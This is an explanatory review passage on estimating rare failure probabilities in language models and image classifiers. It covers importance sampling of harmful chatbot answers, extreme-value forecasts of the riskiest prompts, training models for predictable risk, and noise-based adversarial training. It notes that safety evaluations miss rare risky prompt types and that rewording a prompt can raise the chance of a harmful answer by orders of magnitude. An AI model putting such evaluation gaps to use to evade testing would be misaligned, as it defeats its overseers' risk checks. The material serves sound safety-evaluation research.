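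Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same problem, moving the internal state instead of the text. When errors in both directions were penalized equally, their method was more accurate than the recombination method on two of three models and about equal on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's main loss has this asymmetry, assigning 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The new method also samples from a distribution fitted to the internal states, so a bad fit biases the result. At the rarest rates the reference values are uncertain, since 4.3 billion draws contain only about four events of probability $10^{-9}$.

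### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Chatbots usually generate their words by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often harmful answers occur. They sample answers from a modified model that produces harmful ones more often, use another model to judge them, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the modified one. They mix some of the original model into the modified one so that it can produce any answer the original can.

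On 313 prompts and five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. The reported overall saving is 10 to 20 times. But the comparison excludes prompts for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at probabilities far below $10^{-4}$. The method also produces estimates as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, which could be much too low if the original model gives kinds of harmful answer that the modified one rarely gives.

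### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many random values behaves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a small evaluation set. For each prompt, they measure the probability $P$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log P)$, which rises with $P$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

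$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, and extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 scores above −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00012, and that the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast is then that one prompt in 100,000 scores above −1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.036. So even if the evaluation found almost no risk, the forecast would include a prompt that gets the unwanted behaviour about once in 28 attempts.

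Jones and colleagues used a line fitted to results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest $P$ among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In most of the experiments, $P$ was the probability of one fixed text, which is quick to compute but only a stand-in for the behaviour itself.

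*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the two assumptions the forecast depends on. The line has to stay straight up to the deployment size, and the evaluation set has to include the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in deployment. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, an evaluation on 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other kinds of prompt. In a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was a reply that begins with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested.

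### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large training set into a small "evaluation" part and a large "deployment" part, and forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation part. They then train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. The model could reduce this error by becoming riskier, so they use a score's gradient only when it would lower that score.

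They tested this on a language model told to keep a password secret and on an agent that crosses a grid with traps. Both tests included a rare, risky kind of input that most evaluation sets would miss. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new sets. Calibration means correcting the forecast afterwards, using its errors on the training sets.

| Method | Password | Grid |
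|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Training for low risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training for low risk, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for predictable risk | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable risk, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |

These are squared errors, so a factor of 60 means that a typical error shrinks about eightfold. On the grid, training for predictable risk had an advantage only after calibration. The training also reduced the worst-case risk in both settings. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

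The training sets contained the same rare kinds of input as the test sets, so the model could learn to handle them. The results don't show that training would make the forecast accurate for a kind of failure the developers had never sampled.

### Training against random noise

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train image classifiers to have a low probability of failure rather than a low worst-case loss. They generate attacked images by a partly random search and give slightly less weight to the images with the highest loss. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of random perturbations that the classifier withstood at two noise scales.

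| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Probabilistic training gained 3.6 points over PGD training at the higher noise level but lost 13 points under attack. Across two datasets and two network designs, it beat the best alternative at that noise level by 0.3 to 3.5 points.

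The noise figures can't be shares of all test images, since some exceed the clean accuracy. They probably cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Each figure uses 100 perturbations per image. Even if the network classifies all 100 correctly, the $3/n$ rule allows a failure rate of up to 3% on that image. The experiment therefore measures common failures under strong noise and can't detect rare ones.

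The weighting probably explains little of the gain. With the published setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0. Removing the weights lowered the noise result by 3.1 points on one CIFAR-100 network but raised it slightly on the other, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the weights.

### Probability or worst case?

A failure probability is more useful than adversarial risk when inputs change at random. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose vision system will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, so the manufacturer needs to know whether errors are rare enough. If sensor noise causes an error in one frame in a billion, independently for each frame, then at 30 frames a second the system makes about one error per year of continuous driving. Adversarial risk can't be converted into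 such a rate. It also can't distinguish between two networks that both have an adversarial example near every image, even if noise makes one of them fail a million times as often as the other.

An attacker can search for failures instead of sampling inputs at random. Finding a failure region of one part in $10^9$ takes about a billion random queries, but PGD may reach it in a hundred steps. Webb and colleagues concede that with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more than how common such examples are. Randomized smoothing turns a probability under noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier.

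The failure probability also depends on the distribution that inputs are drawn from. For the linear classifier at $\epsilon=0.4$, it is 1/64 when we sample uniformly from the box, 1/4 from its four corners, and 0 from a box half as wide. Real noise may match none of these. For language models, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$ for the worst of 25 rewordings. A low failure probability on one set of prompts therefore gives little protection against someone who can choose the wording.
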